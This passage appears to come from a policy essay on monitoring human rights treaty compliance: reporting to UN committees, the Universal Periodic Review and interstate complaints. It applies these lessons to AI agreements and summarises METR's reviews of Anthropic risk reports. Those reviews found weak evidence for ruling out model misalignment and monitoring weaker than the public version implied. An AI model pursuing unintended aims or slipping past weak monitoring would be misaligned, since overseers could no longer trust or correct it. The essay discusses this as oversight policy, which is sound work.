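Even if protection has improved as much as the corrected scores suggest, treaties may not be the reason. Chilton and Posner (2018) point out in *Treaties and Human Rights* that the improvement seems to have begun in the 1970s, before states ratified the Convention against Torture in the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s.

Shared trends had already weakened Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's evidence that treaties do harm, and they can just as easily produce false evidence of benefit. The correction that removed the apparent harm may therefore have made treaties look helpful only because of a shared trend.

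A country's past conduct is also a good guide to its later conduct. Chilton and Posner found that scores from 1980, before the convention took effect, accounted for 56% of the variation among countries in 2000. They then tested three treaties against six measures of human rights, using five standard ways of allowing for trends, and found no consistent relationship.

Their last test used imaginary ratifications. They assigned ratification dates to countries at random, reran the analysis many times, and compared the results with those for the real treaties. The real results fell within the range that random dates produced. The authors also cite work by Stephen Chaudoin, Jude Hays and Raymond Hicks, who showed that common research designs could make international institutions appear to improve things they have nothing to do with. Its title was *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*

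None of this shows that treaties do nothing. If a treaty improved every country by the same amount, the scores from 1980 would predict those from 2000 just as well. If Goodman and Jinks are right that states begin to change before they ratify, part of a treaty's effect will look like a trend that was already under way. Chilton and Posner also didn't test whether treaties work only in certain countries, which is what many favourable studies claim. Simmons, for example, found benefits mostly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

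### Finding a fair comparison

Even perfect data would leave the selection effect. Researchers have tried three main ways around it.

An instrumental variable affects a state's conduct only by changing its chance of ratifying. For example, some constitutions make treaties harder to ratify, so researchers can compare countries where ratification is easy with those where it is difficult. But a constitution that requires several votes to ratify a treaty may also contain other checks on the government, which could restrain the police directly. Reinbold considers valid instruments hard to find and prefers matching.

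Matching compares each ratifying state with a similar state that hasn't ratified. It can account for income, population or past conduct, but not for a minister's private determination to reform.

A synthetic control is a more elaborate form of matching. When no single country is similar enough, the researcher builds a comparison from several. A blend of 60% of one country's record and 40% of another's might closely track a third country's record before it joined a treaty. Any gap between the two after it joined is an estimate of the treaty's effect.

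Reinbold used this method on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has joined. That leaves almost no non-members to compare with members today, but states joined at different times. About a third joined in 1990, a third in 1991 or 1992, and the rest later. Reinbold compared 43 less developed countries that joined in 1990 with combinations of 21 that joined after 1992, matching them on their records from 1985 to 1989, including population, income, aid and democracy.

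The countries that joined early were poorer on average and had worse child health. Before the treaty, 54% of their infants received a measles vaccine, against 65% in the countries that joined late, so simply comparing the two groups would have been unfair.

Over the first three years, joining was associated with an extra rise of about 4 to 5% in vaccination rates. The increase was statistically significant for four of the five vaccines and remained detectable for up to seven years. Deaths among infants and children under five fell by about an extra one or two per 1,000 births, but chance could explain this. When Reinbold used a more conventional regression, every estimate pointed towards a benefit, but none was quite statistically significant.

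This is fairly good evidence that a treaty helped. Vaccination rates are also less affected by monitors becoming stricter over time, because "vaccinated" meant the same thing in 1985 as in 1995.

The main doubt is about timing, because the UN held a World Summit for Children in 1990, and a government keen enough to join the convention that year may have been expanding its clinics anyway. Most governments are also happy to vaccinate children if they can afford it, so the result is more encouraging for duties that governments don't mind than for a ban on something they want to do.

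### Interpreting AI incident counts

The count of AI incidents, cases in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, has many of the same weaknesses. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The figure came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news coverage. The increase could have come from more dangerous systems, wider use or more attention from journalists, and the total can't show how much each contributed.

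An agreement that requires developers to report serious incidents will probably raise the number reported at first, because companies will have to disclose failures they used to keep to themselves. The number could rise even while companies test their models more carefully and secure them better. Opponents could then cite the rise as proof that the agreement had failed, and a country that hid its incidents would appear to have the best record.

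This inference from human rights data may not hold for AI agreements, because different people would do the reporting. Amnesty and the State Department are usually outsiders, whereas AI developers would file many of the reports on themselves. A change in the number of reported violations might therefore reflect developers' willingness to disclose more than how hard anyone was looking.

The parties would need an estimate of how many incidents go unreported, which they could get by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year, while journalists and outside researchers independently find 30, of which 15 are also on the developers' list. The developers reported half of the incidents outsiders found. If they also reported half of all the others, the true total is about 120.

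If the same method had given a total of 200 incidents before the agreement, incidents would have fallen by 40%, even if developers had reported only 20 of them at that time. The estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent. If the most conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

Developers could also hold drills, in which a tester secretly stages an incident and sees whether staff report it. If staff catch three out of ten staged incidents before the agreement and six out of ten a year later, the parties will know that detection has doubled.

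These measurements are useful only if they start before the agreement does. Two or three years of earlier data would be much better than one, because a single year can't show a trend. The parties should define an incident the same way the agreement will. They should also record how much people use the systems, because twice as many incidents would be an improvement if use had grown tenfold.

They should also keep the original description of each incident, not just its category. Definitions will change as the technology does, and reviewers could then reclassify old cases under the new ones. Pages are missing from the State Department's 1981 report on Guatemala, so nobody can reclassify whatever those pages described.

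It would help to track a few outcomes that are hard to hide or redefine, such as deaths. But the dispute over massacres and torture is a reason not to rely on them too much. A year without deaths might be very weak evidence that developers were testing their models properly.

A comparison group would be harder to arrange. Reinbold had 21 countries that joined late, but only a few countries have leading AI developers, and an agreement might bring them all in on the same day. The parties could introduce some duties at different companies on different dates, preferably chosen at random. The companies still waiting would then serve as a comparison group for a few months. This delay would be reasonable for a new reporting form, but much harder to justify for a safeguard against a catastrophe.

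## Periodic reports to expert committees

Every party to a core UN human rights treaty must report regularly to that treaty's expert committee on its own compliance. Most of the studies described so far found that joining a treaty had little effect by itself. Reporting is the least demanding kind of monitoring that might add to that effect. Many international agreements rely on little else, so an AI agreement probably would too.

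### One review cycle

The Committee against Torture has ten members, and the other committees have up to 23. The states that belong to each treaty nominate and elect the committee's members for four-year terms. A state that joins the torture convention must submit its first report within a year and another at least every four years (Creamer and Simmons 2015, *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*). The reports describe the laws, court practice and administrative measures that put the treaty into effect.

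Under the older procedure, the government writes its report first and the committee replies with a "list of issues", a set of written questions about whatever the report left out. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the committee sends its questions first and the government's answers serve as the report. According to the CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee*, the Committee, which monitors the Covenant, scheduled one list of the older kind for its March 2026 session, for Rwanda, and eight of the newer kind, including those for Belgium, Mexico and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

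Governments find it harder to pad a report when the committee sends its questions before they write it. They often fill their reports with long extracts from legislation, and critics have singled out the United States for this. It is difficult to answer a question such as "how many officers did you prosecute last year for beating detainees?" by quoting a statute.

While the government drafts its answers, civil society groups prepare their shadow reports. Suppose the government writes that every detainee has a legal right to see a lawyer within 24 hours, and an association of defence lawyers sends the committee a list of forty clients who waited more than a week. The committee still cannot enter a police station, but it can begin to verify the government's report using evidence the government doesn't control. If no such group exists, or its members are afraid to write, the committee has few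 other ways to check the report.

A government delegation then travels to Geneva and takes the experts' questions in public, usually in two meetings of about three hours on consecutive days. The UN calls this a "constructive dialogue". The experts can ask about the forty clients, but the delegation does not have to answer.

Afterwards the committee publishes its "concluding observations", in which it notes any progress, lists its concerns and recommends changes. Most lawyers do not consider the observations binding. The Committee against Torture picks out a few urgent recommendations and asks for a written reply within a year. It usually asks about the rest in the next cycle, so a ministry that ignored a recommendation about access to lawyers can expect to be asked about it four years later.

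### Late reports and flattering reports

Many governments file their reports late or never. The torture convention had 162 parties at the end of 2017. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) found that 15.4% of them (about 25 states) had never filed a first report and another 22.8% (about 37) had a later report overdue.

The record had looked much worse in June 2011, when the convention had 147 parties. Thirty of them had not filed a first report (Somalia's was twenty years late), and 122 had between one and five later reports outstanding. But the 2011 count treated a state as late even when the committee had agreed to a new deadline, which may explain much of the difference.

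Reporting on torture is worse than reporting on racial discrimination, women's rights or children's rights. Creamer and Simmons point out that the torture convention covers prisons, police and paramilitary forces, which governments regard as internal security matters and have more reason to hide.

They also found that a government was more likely to report when more of its neighbours did and when it had a national human rights institution. This is a public watchdog that can help draft the report and chase other ministries for information. Countries that had recently become more democratic were less likely to report than countries with stable regimes, perhaps because their ministries were in upheaval.

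But when new democracies did report, they were much more likely to engage with the committee's criticisms. Creamer and Simmons scored every report submitted since the committee began its work, giving high marks to those that openly admitted failures and responded to earlier recommendations. More democratic governments scored higher. Autocracies also file reports, but they often whitewash their records.

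The scores measure candour, which isn't the same as accuracy, since a government could admit to overcrowded cells and say nothing about electric shocks. Even so, the pattern undermines using either punctuality or the number of admitted failures to judge compliance. A disorganised new democracy that has stopped torturing people may miss its report, while a dictatorship that still tortures may file on time. Counting the failures described in reports will tend to rank honest governments below dishonest ones.

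### The effect of repeated reviews

Periodic reviews may still affect states' conduct. Simmons and Creamer ran the first systematic test of this, studying 154 parties to the torture convention between 1988 and 2014. They compared parties that had been through more reviews with those that had been through fewer. This avoids the comparison between members and non-members that caused problems for Hathaway, but it creates a different problem because states partly choose when to report.

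Suppose a government closes a secret prison because of its first review and, with less to hide, submits its next report on time. Its better conduct is then both a result of the first review and a cause of the second. Researchers who hold conduct constant will remove the benefit of the first review from their estimate, while those who ignore conduct will credit the second review with a willingness to reform that the government already had.

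Simmons and Creamer dealt with this using a marginal structural model, a method epidemiologists developed for patients whose treatment changes as their health changes. They first estimated how likely each state was to be reviewed in a given year, given its record up to then. They then gave more weight to states that were reviewed when review was unlikely, or not reviewed when it was likely.

In a hypothetical sample, 100 states are becoming more democratic, of which 80 are reviewed, and 100 are becoming less democratic, of which 20 are reviewed. Four-fifths of the reviewed states were already becoming more democratic, so reviews would appear to work even if they had no effect. The method weights each state by one divided by the probability of its actual outcome, reviewed or unreviewed. Among the states becoming more democratic, each of the 80 reviewed states counts as 1.25 states and each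 of the 20 unreviewed states counts as 5, so both groups add up to 100. The same calculation for the other 100 states also gives two groups of 100. The reviewed and unreviewed groups now contain the same mix of states, so any remaining difference in conduct can be attributed to the reviews. The model repeats this for every year and multiplies each state's weights together to account for its whole history.

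The outcome was Fariss's protection score, which measures state violence and corrects for stricter monitoring. A single review had an estimated effect of 0.149, barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review cycle was associated with a gain of 0.234.

The score has no natural unit such as prisoners or beatings, but the earlier example of Fariss's model shows roughly how large a gain of 0.234 is. In that example, a country with a protection score of 0 had a 27% chance of being rated as a place of frequent torture in a given year. If monitors' standards stay the same, a gain of one unit cuts the chance to 12%, and a gain of 0.234 cuts it to just under 23%. If every cycle adds the same amount, four cycles would cut it to about 13%, which would take at least sixteen years on the official timetable.

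That improvement is useful but slow, and the evidence for it depends on an assumption that nobody can test directly. The weights correct only for what researchers can measure. A reforming justice minister might both send the reports on time and stop the beatings, and no dataset records how determined a minister is. Simmons and Creamer therefore calculated how large such a hidden advantage, which they called alpha, would have to be to undo their result. The result stayed statistically significant at the 5% level up to an alpha of 0.1.

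The finding holds even if the states with more reviews would anyway have scored up to 0.1 higher than states with similar records. In the same illustration, a difference of 0.1 changes the 27% to 25%. One determined minister could plausibly make that much difference, so the margin for error is small.

The dispute over how to measure abuse gives two further reasons for caution. A state's total of completed reviews can only go up, and Fariss's scores have also risen since the late 1970s, so the estimate depends on how well the model separates the effect of reviews from the passage of time. The scores may also reflect massacres and political killings more than torture, as Cingranelli and Filippov argued. If so, the study is evidence that repeated review is associated with less state violence, but weaker evidence about torture.

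Creamer and Simmons found a similar pattern in a 2018 study of the UN convention on discrimination against women, in which women's rights improved as reviews accumulated. Seeing the pattern under a second treaty makes the torture result less likely to be a fluke. But the governments that keep returning to Geneva for reviews may be the ones that already care about women's rights, so that commitment, rather than the reviews, could still explain the improvement.

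Together, the two studies are the best evidence that this kind of monitoring changes what states do. They also suggest why earlier researchers could have missed the effect. Hathaway and others measured whether a state had joined a treaty, or for how long, and grouped parties that had been through five reviews with parties that had never filed a report.

### How a review could change conduct

*The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) draws on several treaties and many countries to document four ways a committee that can't punish anyone can still influence a government.

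Periodic reporting may influence a state's behavior in four ways. First, officials who prepare reports and defend them in Geneva may come to accept the treaty's standards as their own, a process called elite socialization. Second, governments learn practical things. For example, a ministry that has to report how many people died in custody may discover that nobody keeps count, and then start counting. Third, people at home use the committee's findings to press their own government. Fourth, the law develops as the committees' interpretations of vague treaty language build up into standards that judges and legislators can apply.

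All four would take time, which fits the finding that one review does little and several do more. A civil servant may forget a single hearing, but a department that expects another in four years has a reason to keep records. Evidence that these things happen doesn't show how much each contributes. For example, a ministry might set up an excellent system for counting deaths in custody without preventing any.

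These routes require officials who can be persuaded, ministries that are willing to comply but don't know how, or citizens who are free to complain. Reviews are therefore likely to fail when a government deliberately tortures its opponents and has silenced everyone who might object, because none of these conditions holds.

### Reviews lost to the UN's cash shortage

If repeated reviews matter, postponing them does harm, and the UN has postponed many. The committees depend on the UN's regular budget, which has run short of cash because some member states pay late or not at all.

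A budget rule makes the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return any unspent part of its approved budget to its members, even if it never received that money. Global Policy Forum, a research group that follows the UN's finances, gives an example in *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026*. If the UN has an approved budget of $1 billion, receives only $800 million because some members don't pay, and spends $900 million, it must return $100 million. In early 2026 the UN had to return $227 million under this rule.

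The committees lost 30% of their meeting time in 2025, or 28 weeks, which delayed 39 state reviews. These figures come from *UN financial crisis*, a compilation by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva campaign group. The Committee against Torture cancelled a session for lack of cash for the first time and put off six country reviews. The Human Rights Committee cancelled its autumn session, also a first. By January 2026, 332 state reports were awaiting review across all the committees.

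Cuts continued in 2026, when several committees shortened their sessions by a week or more. The committee on women's rights cancelled its summer session, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls*. In May 2025 that committee had 33 reports waiting for review, while only ten states were late in submitting theirs, so it was already causing more delay than the governments it monitors. The disability committee had a backlog of 54 reports, nearly five years' work, and more than thirty of its member states had never had a review.

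The Human Rights Committee reviewed five of the 175 parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in March 2026 (Andorra, Canada, Chad, Moldova and Slovakia), according to a meeting summary by UN Geneva (2026). The committees now expect to hold two sessions a year instead of three. At five states a session, the Human Rights Committee would need more than seventeen years to review every party once.

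If each cycle really adds 0.234, doubling the interval from four years to eight would cut the expected gain over sixteen years from 0.94 to 0.47. Delay also makes the remaining reviews worse, because the campaign groups that write shadow reports have to cover more years with the same staff, and the government can say that a recommendation from a decade ago is out of date.

States seem to have responded by reporting less. The committee on economic, social and cultural rights has complained that reporting has declined as the backlog has grown, according to UN Geneva (2026). A ministry has little reason to give much attention to a report that nobody will read for five years. But the system had always relied on some states reporting late, because each new ratification added to the committees' workloads and their meeting time did not keep up. If every state had reported on time, the backlog would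 have appeared much sooner.

Some states deliberately withhold money from the committees and others pay late, but the committees lose the same meeting time either way. An AI agreement could avoid this by collecting several years' money in advance or by charging the developers under review. Either option would cost the states and companies little. It would be a mistake to pay the reviewers from a general budget that any one government can hold up.

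### Reports under the first AI schemes

Two AI schemes already depend on self-reporting. One is the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose parties report to a conference of government representatives. The human rights record suggests what to expect from those reports, although this is an inference from one field to another.

Some parties will submit their first reports late. Many of these reports will describe legislation, often laws that the party already had. States tend to copy their neighbours, so the first few reports may set the standard for the rest. A conference that wants candid reports should therefore encourage its most candid members to report early.

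The convention lacks independent experts and an established flow of shadow reports, the two features that make a treaty body's review more than a collection of filed reports. The conference can hold public hearings, though, which could become a channel for outside evidence. Without amending the treaty, it could also copy the simplified procedure and send each party specific questions, such as how many AI systems its regulators had tested and how many they had rejected.

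The other scheme applies to companies. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers. Companies answer the same questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and like the simplified UN procedure, it begins with questions. But no committee of experts then calls the company in for further questions. Without such follow-up, the exchange in the detainee example would have ended with the statement that everyone has the right to a lawyer within 24 hours.

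Participation in the framework is also voluntary, so those with the least to hide are the most willing to take part, a problem Hathaway found with optional complaint clauses. A company that answers every question may well be safer than one that ignores them, but the questionnaire may not have made it safer.

The inference from torture reports to AI reports is weakest on whether repeated reporting would improve conduct, as it seems to have done for torture. The benefit should carry over well if it comes mainly from officials learning to keep records, because AI regulators are new and have a lot to learn. It may carry over badly if it comes from citizens demanding their rights, because hardly anyone outside an AI company would know that it had skipped a safety test, whereas prisoners and their families know when the police have beaten someone.

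### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Someone with access to the company's unpublished material might know. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that argue, for each of several dangers, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. During 2026 it let METR, an outside non-profit that tests advanced AI models, review parts of these reports.

METR (2026) first examined a chapter of the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. The reviewers agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The chapter relied heavily on a survey about how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing response as negative. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had relied on the report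 alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded them that it was right.

A reader who checked only whether the company's conclusion was correct would have missed the weakness of its survey. That matters for the next report, because the company could use the same survey to support the same reassuring conclusion about a more dangerous model.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October and covered the August edition. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low. The reviewers, all from METR, worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

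Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

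This last finding is the clearest case of what a reviewer with private access can add. The public report would score rather well by Creamer and Simmons's standard, since it admitted an embarrassing lapse that became the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Yet it still gave too favourable a picture of the company's monitoring, and nobody could have learned that from the public version.

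Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research showed a similar gap. The public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two overall plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

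METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Under an AI agreement, crossing such a threshold might trigger extra duties, which would give the developer an interest in placing itself just below it.

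### The limits of confidential review

A reviewer with private access can't always show the public what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the reviewers state their main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the removed material could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

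A treaty body seldom has this difficulty. It may have to hide a witness's name, but publishing that police use electric shocks gives no other country an advantage. Details of how an AI company speeds up its research could be worth a great deal to a rival, especially a foreign government. A party to an AI agreement would therefore have better grounds for demanding redactions than a party to the torture convention, and could more easily use them to hide a violation. Reviewers should at least have the right to disclose what kind of evidence is missing, as METR did, because otherwise readers couldn't tell a full review from one stripped of important evidence.

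The terms of the October misalignment review gave Anthropic more control, because the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic used neither power, though another company with the same terms could have blocked publication. The reviewers made small edits in response to Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions.

The blogger SE Gyges doubts that such reviewers can restrain a company at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges points out that METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, that it has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and theirs, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside evaluators employee-like access and likened them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't withdraw its supervisors' access.

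The criticism is fair about METR's powers but less persuasive about the usefulness of its reviews, in which METR publicly criticized the company's evidence several times. Treaty bodies have a similar weakness, since the states under review choose the experts. Writing METR's access into law would fix the problem in its case, because access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

Anthropic's cooperation is also weak evidence of how other companies would behave, because Anthropic volunteered and the companies with the most to hide may not. METR's work shows what private access can reveal when a developer allows it, but an agreement would have to secure the same access from developers that would rather refuse.

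### Duties that reports can serve

Self-reports suit procedural duties. If an agreement requires a safety plan before each large training run, the secretariat can check whether the plan has arrived, and experts can question the party to learn whether anyone has thought it through. Experience with the torture convention suggests publishing a list of late reporters, sending specific questions in advance, and accepting shadow reports from the start. A party should also be able to admit a failure without being treated as the worst offender.

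Reports can help with conduct duties, such as testing models before staff use them or protecting their weights. Repeated review seems to have improved compliance with the torture ban, which is also a conduct duty, but the gains were gradual and the evidence for them is fragile. AI developers may train several generations of models in the four years between two UN reviews, so a committee on that timetable would be asking about systems no longer in use. Reviews every six months, by people who can read the unpublished version of the reports, would be much more useful, though the reviewers would still depend largely on documents the company had written.

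Self-reports are weakest for verifying limits on quantity. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁶ operations, and a government reports that its largest run used 8 × 10²⁵. The report would look the same if the true figure were 3 × 10²⁶. A committee's questions might expose a vague safety plan, because the delegation would have to explain it, but a false number needs no explanation. A prohibited run could also be over long before the next review. The declaration would still be worth collecting, because it commits the government to a figure that someone with independent evidence could later disprove.

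## Review and accusation by other governments

Other governments can embarrass a state, as a committee of experts can, but they can also withhold trade or weapons sales. The UN lets governments question each member's human rights record in a regular public review, and several treaties also let one state file a formal complaint about another. States have made tens of thousands of recommendations in the reviews but have filed almost no complaints.

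### How a review works

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) began in 2008, after the UN's old Human Rights Commission had lost its credibility. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, had concluded that states joined the Commission to shield themselves from criticism or to criticise others. Every UN member now comes up for review roughly every four and a half years, on all its human rights obligations. A government can't avoid review by declining to ratify a treaty or accept an optional clause, so in principle the UPR has no selection effect.

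Each review starts from three documents: the government's own report, a UN compilation of findings by its committees and agencies, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and other outsiders. A public session of three and a half hours follows in Geneva. The reviewed state has 70 minutes to speak and all other governments share 140, according to Terman and Voeten (2017) in *The relational politics of shame*. Any UN member may speak, but campaign groups may only watch, according to Lane and Storey (2026) in *Achieving Universality*. The groups therefore lobby diplomats beforehand to raise concerns on their behalf.

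According to Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), 80 states made 243 recommendations to Latvia on 11 May 2026. If they had shared 140 minutes equally, each would have had 105 seconds for about three recommendations. Latvian ministries, the prosecutor general's office and the ombudsman then gave their views, and the cabinet approved the country's position on 30 June.

The reviewed state must either "support" each recommendation, which means accepting it, or "note" it, which is a polite refusal. Three or four months after the review, the Human Rights Council spends an hour adopting the outcome, and campaign groups may finally comment. Magazzeni (2026), who heads the board of the monitoring group UPR Info, calls this stage "quite formalistic" because speakers mostly discuss which recommendations the state accepted, not how it will carry them out. At the next review, other governments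 can ask what the state did about the recommendations.

Thirteen states completed this process in early 2026. UPR Info (2026) counted 2,967 recommendations to them, an average of 228 each, and the states accepted 79%. Libya received the most, 334.

Many recommendations ask for very little, which raises the overall acceptance rate. Terman and Voeten sorted 41,066 recommendations into three levels by how much they asked for. States accepted 96% of those that offered praise or asked for minimal action, such as sharing best practices, 84% of those that asked for something general, and 56% of those that demanded a change in behaviour.

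### Criticism from friends and rivals

Terman and Voeten examined whether it mattered who was speaking. Their data covered the reviews of 192 countries in the first cycle and 112 in the second. They measured the closeness of two governments by the similarity of their votes in the UN General Assembly, and also recorded military alliances, arms sales and aid.

Friendly governments were more likely to speak, but they were gentler. A reviewer whose voting record was one standard deviation closer to the reviewed state's (a typical difference between pairs of states) made recommendations that were milder by 0.13 on the three-level scale. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France, the former colonial power, avoided the subject of torture.

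However, governments were more willing to accept recommendations from friendly states. The same difference in voting raised the chance of acceptance by six percentage points, and by eight when the recommendation required a change in behaviour. Recommendations from a country that supplied the state with arms were about five points more likely to be accepted. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations on the same broad subject and at the same level of severity. They also allowed for some states accepting nearly everything and others criticising everyone.

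They argue that a rival loses little by criticizing a government, so that government can dismiss the criticism as hostility. A friendly government risks damaging a useful relationship by complaining, which suggests that it cares about the issue and might act on it.

Coordination between friendly governments could explain at least part of the result. Governments recruit friendly speakers before their reviews, and a friendly government could easily ask what the government under review plans to accept and then recommend exactly that. The study's controls might not detect this because they sort recommendations into only eight subjects and three levels. For example, "close the military courts" and "build a new courthouse" could both count as demanding recommendations about justice.

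In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Joshua Byun used UPR data to show that states also tend to criticise their adversaries on issues that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy, and raise less sensitive issues with their partners. For example, a rival might ask about jailed opposition leaders, while a friend asks about girls' schooling. Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* finds that criticism from adversaries often backfires. The governments with the most influence over a repressive state are therefore the least likely to press it on the issues where pressure is most needed.

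Politics is only part of what determines reviewers' recommendations. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (Cox 2019) found that states with worse records on women's rights received more recommendations about them. Women's rights is also one of the easier subjects to raise. In Terman and Voeten's data, states were ten points more likely than the baseline to accept recommendations about women, children and trafficking, and six points less likely to accept those about migration.

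### From acceptance to action

A government gives up nothing by accepting a recommendation until it has to act on it. UPR Info checked progress two and a half years after reviews and found that states had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they had accepted, compared with 19% of those they hadn't.

That difference could be another selection effect. If a government accepts only recommendations to do what it already planned, it will carry out far more of the recommendations it accepts than of the others, even if the review changed nothing. *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (Carraro 2019) similarly criticizes UPR Info's studies for ignoring other possible causes and notes that independent work on the question is scarce.

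The figures imply a rough upper limit on the influence of friendly governments. Even if acceptance caused the whole 29-point gap, a six-point rise in acceptance would produce fewer than two extra reforms per hundred recommendations, and most of those would be partial.

Carraro surveyed diplomats and treaty body members and interviewed forty of them. Most respondents who judged the UPR thought it put substantial public pressure on states, while only a little over a third said the same of the treaty bodies. A majority also thought the UPR created strong pressure between governments. One interviewee explained that a recommendation is hard to reject because the recommending country's name appears in brackets after it.

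Only half of respondents thought the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) gave a largely accurate picture of a state's record, while a substantial majority thought the treaty bodies did. One interviewee suggested removing the country names from the UPR reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respected human rights more, and expected them to get it wrong. UPR recommendations were also vaguer than those of the treaty bodies. Of the 46,584 made by May 2016, only 34% asked for a specific action.

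Carraro concludes that the committees are more useful to governments that want to improve, and that the Universal Periodic Review is better at pushing governments that don't. That is plausible, but it rests on the opinions of people who work in the system and have reason to think it matters. One of them praised North Korea's "huge progress" because it accepted more than a hundred recommendations in its second review after accepting none in its first, which isn't evidence that conditions in its prison camps changed.

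The best statistical evidence of an effect on conduct comes from Simmons and Creamer's study of the torture convention. That study concerns review by the committees, which Carraro's respondents thought exerted less pressure than the UPR. A similar study would be difficult for the UPR because it covers every state, which leaves no unreviewed group for comparison. But the UN drew lots to decide the order of reviews, so the states reviewed in 2008 should be broadly similar to those still waiting in 2011. Researchers could compare the two groups, though three years is a short time in which to detect reform.

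### Absent states

The UN human rights office still advertises "100% participation" in the UPR. Lane and Storey show that this hasn't been true for some time.

Israel was the first state to boycott its own review. It broke off relations with the Human Rights Council in March 2012 over an inquiry into Israeli settlements, and its delegation did not attend the review on 29 January 2013. The Council postponed the review, and after months of diplomacy Israel attended a new session on 29 October 2013. The boycott therefore did not end the process, although Israel also missed the meetings in 2014 and 2018 that adopted the outcomes of its reviews.

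Nicaragua took part in its November 2024 review by recorded video and received 279 recommendations. It then left the Council and never said which ones it accepted. The Council postponed the final stage twice and had not adopted the outcome by July 2026. Myanmar's reviews have been on hold since the 2021 coup because the UN has not decided who represents the country.

The United States went further by announcing in August 2025 that it would not take part in its review that November. It sent neither a report nor a delegation. A United Nations (2025) video record shows the Council dealing with the absence in less than ten minutes on 7 November. The Council called on the United States to cooperate and rescheduled the review for a year later.

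The United States was again absent from its UN human rights review on 10 November 2026. A State Department spokesperson called the UN Human Rights Council an "irredeemable body" that "makes a mockery of human rights", according to CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026). In *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for a stronger response this time and urged governments to impose consequences.

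Reports differ on what the Council did next. Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) says the Council postponed the review until January 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026), which summarises reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, says the Council postponed the discussion of how to respond. Either way, the United States had faced no penalty beyond criticism. The fourth cycle of reviews ends in 2027, so the country could miss that cycle entirely.

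The Council responded to Israel and the United States in much the same way, postponing their reviews and appealing to them to return, but only Israel came back. The procedure evidently can't compel governments to attend. Almost all of them attended as long as they thought staying away would harm them more than taking part, and the United States, a powerful government, has now decided that it wouldn't.

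### Formal complaints

Several UN human rights treaties let one state complain about another to the treaty's expert committee. Most of these procedures, including the one in Article 21 of the torture convention, apply only to states that have accepted them. For about half a century, no state filed a complaint under any of them.

Governments filed three complaints against other governments in 2018, all under the convention on racial discrimination, whose complaint procedure binds every party automatically. Qatar accused Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates of discriminating against Qataris after those governments cut ties with it and expelled its citizens. Palestine accused Israel of discriminating against Palestinians. Qatar stopped pursuing its two cases after the Gulf governments reconciled in 2021, and a conciliation commission did not report on Palestine's case until 2024. No other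 complaints between governments appear to have followed by 2024.

Qatar and Palestine were defending their own people, and they had little goodwill left to lose with the governments they accused. Most potential accusers have more goodwill to lose, and another state's abuses seldom harm them.

Even when other states have a stake, each may prefer to let another complain. Suppose an accuser would lose 5 points in trade and cooperation, and the accusation would benefit each of ten states by 2 points. The ten would gain 20 points in total, but any state that complained would lose more than it gained, so none does. The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) reduces this loss because every state takes a turn and criticism is routine, so a diplomat can make recommendations to another state without starting a quarrel.

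### Challenge inspections

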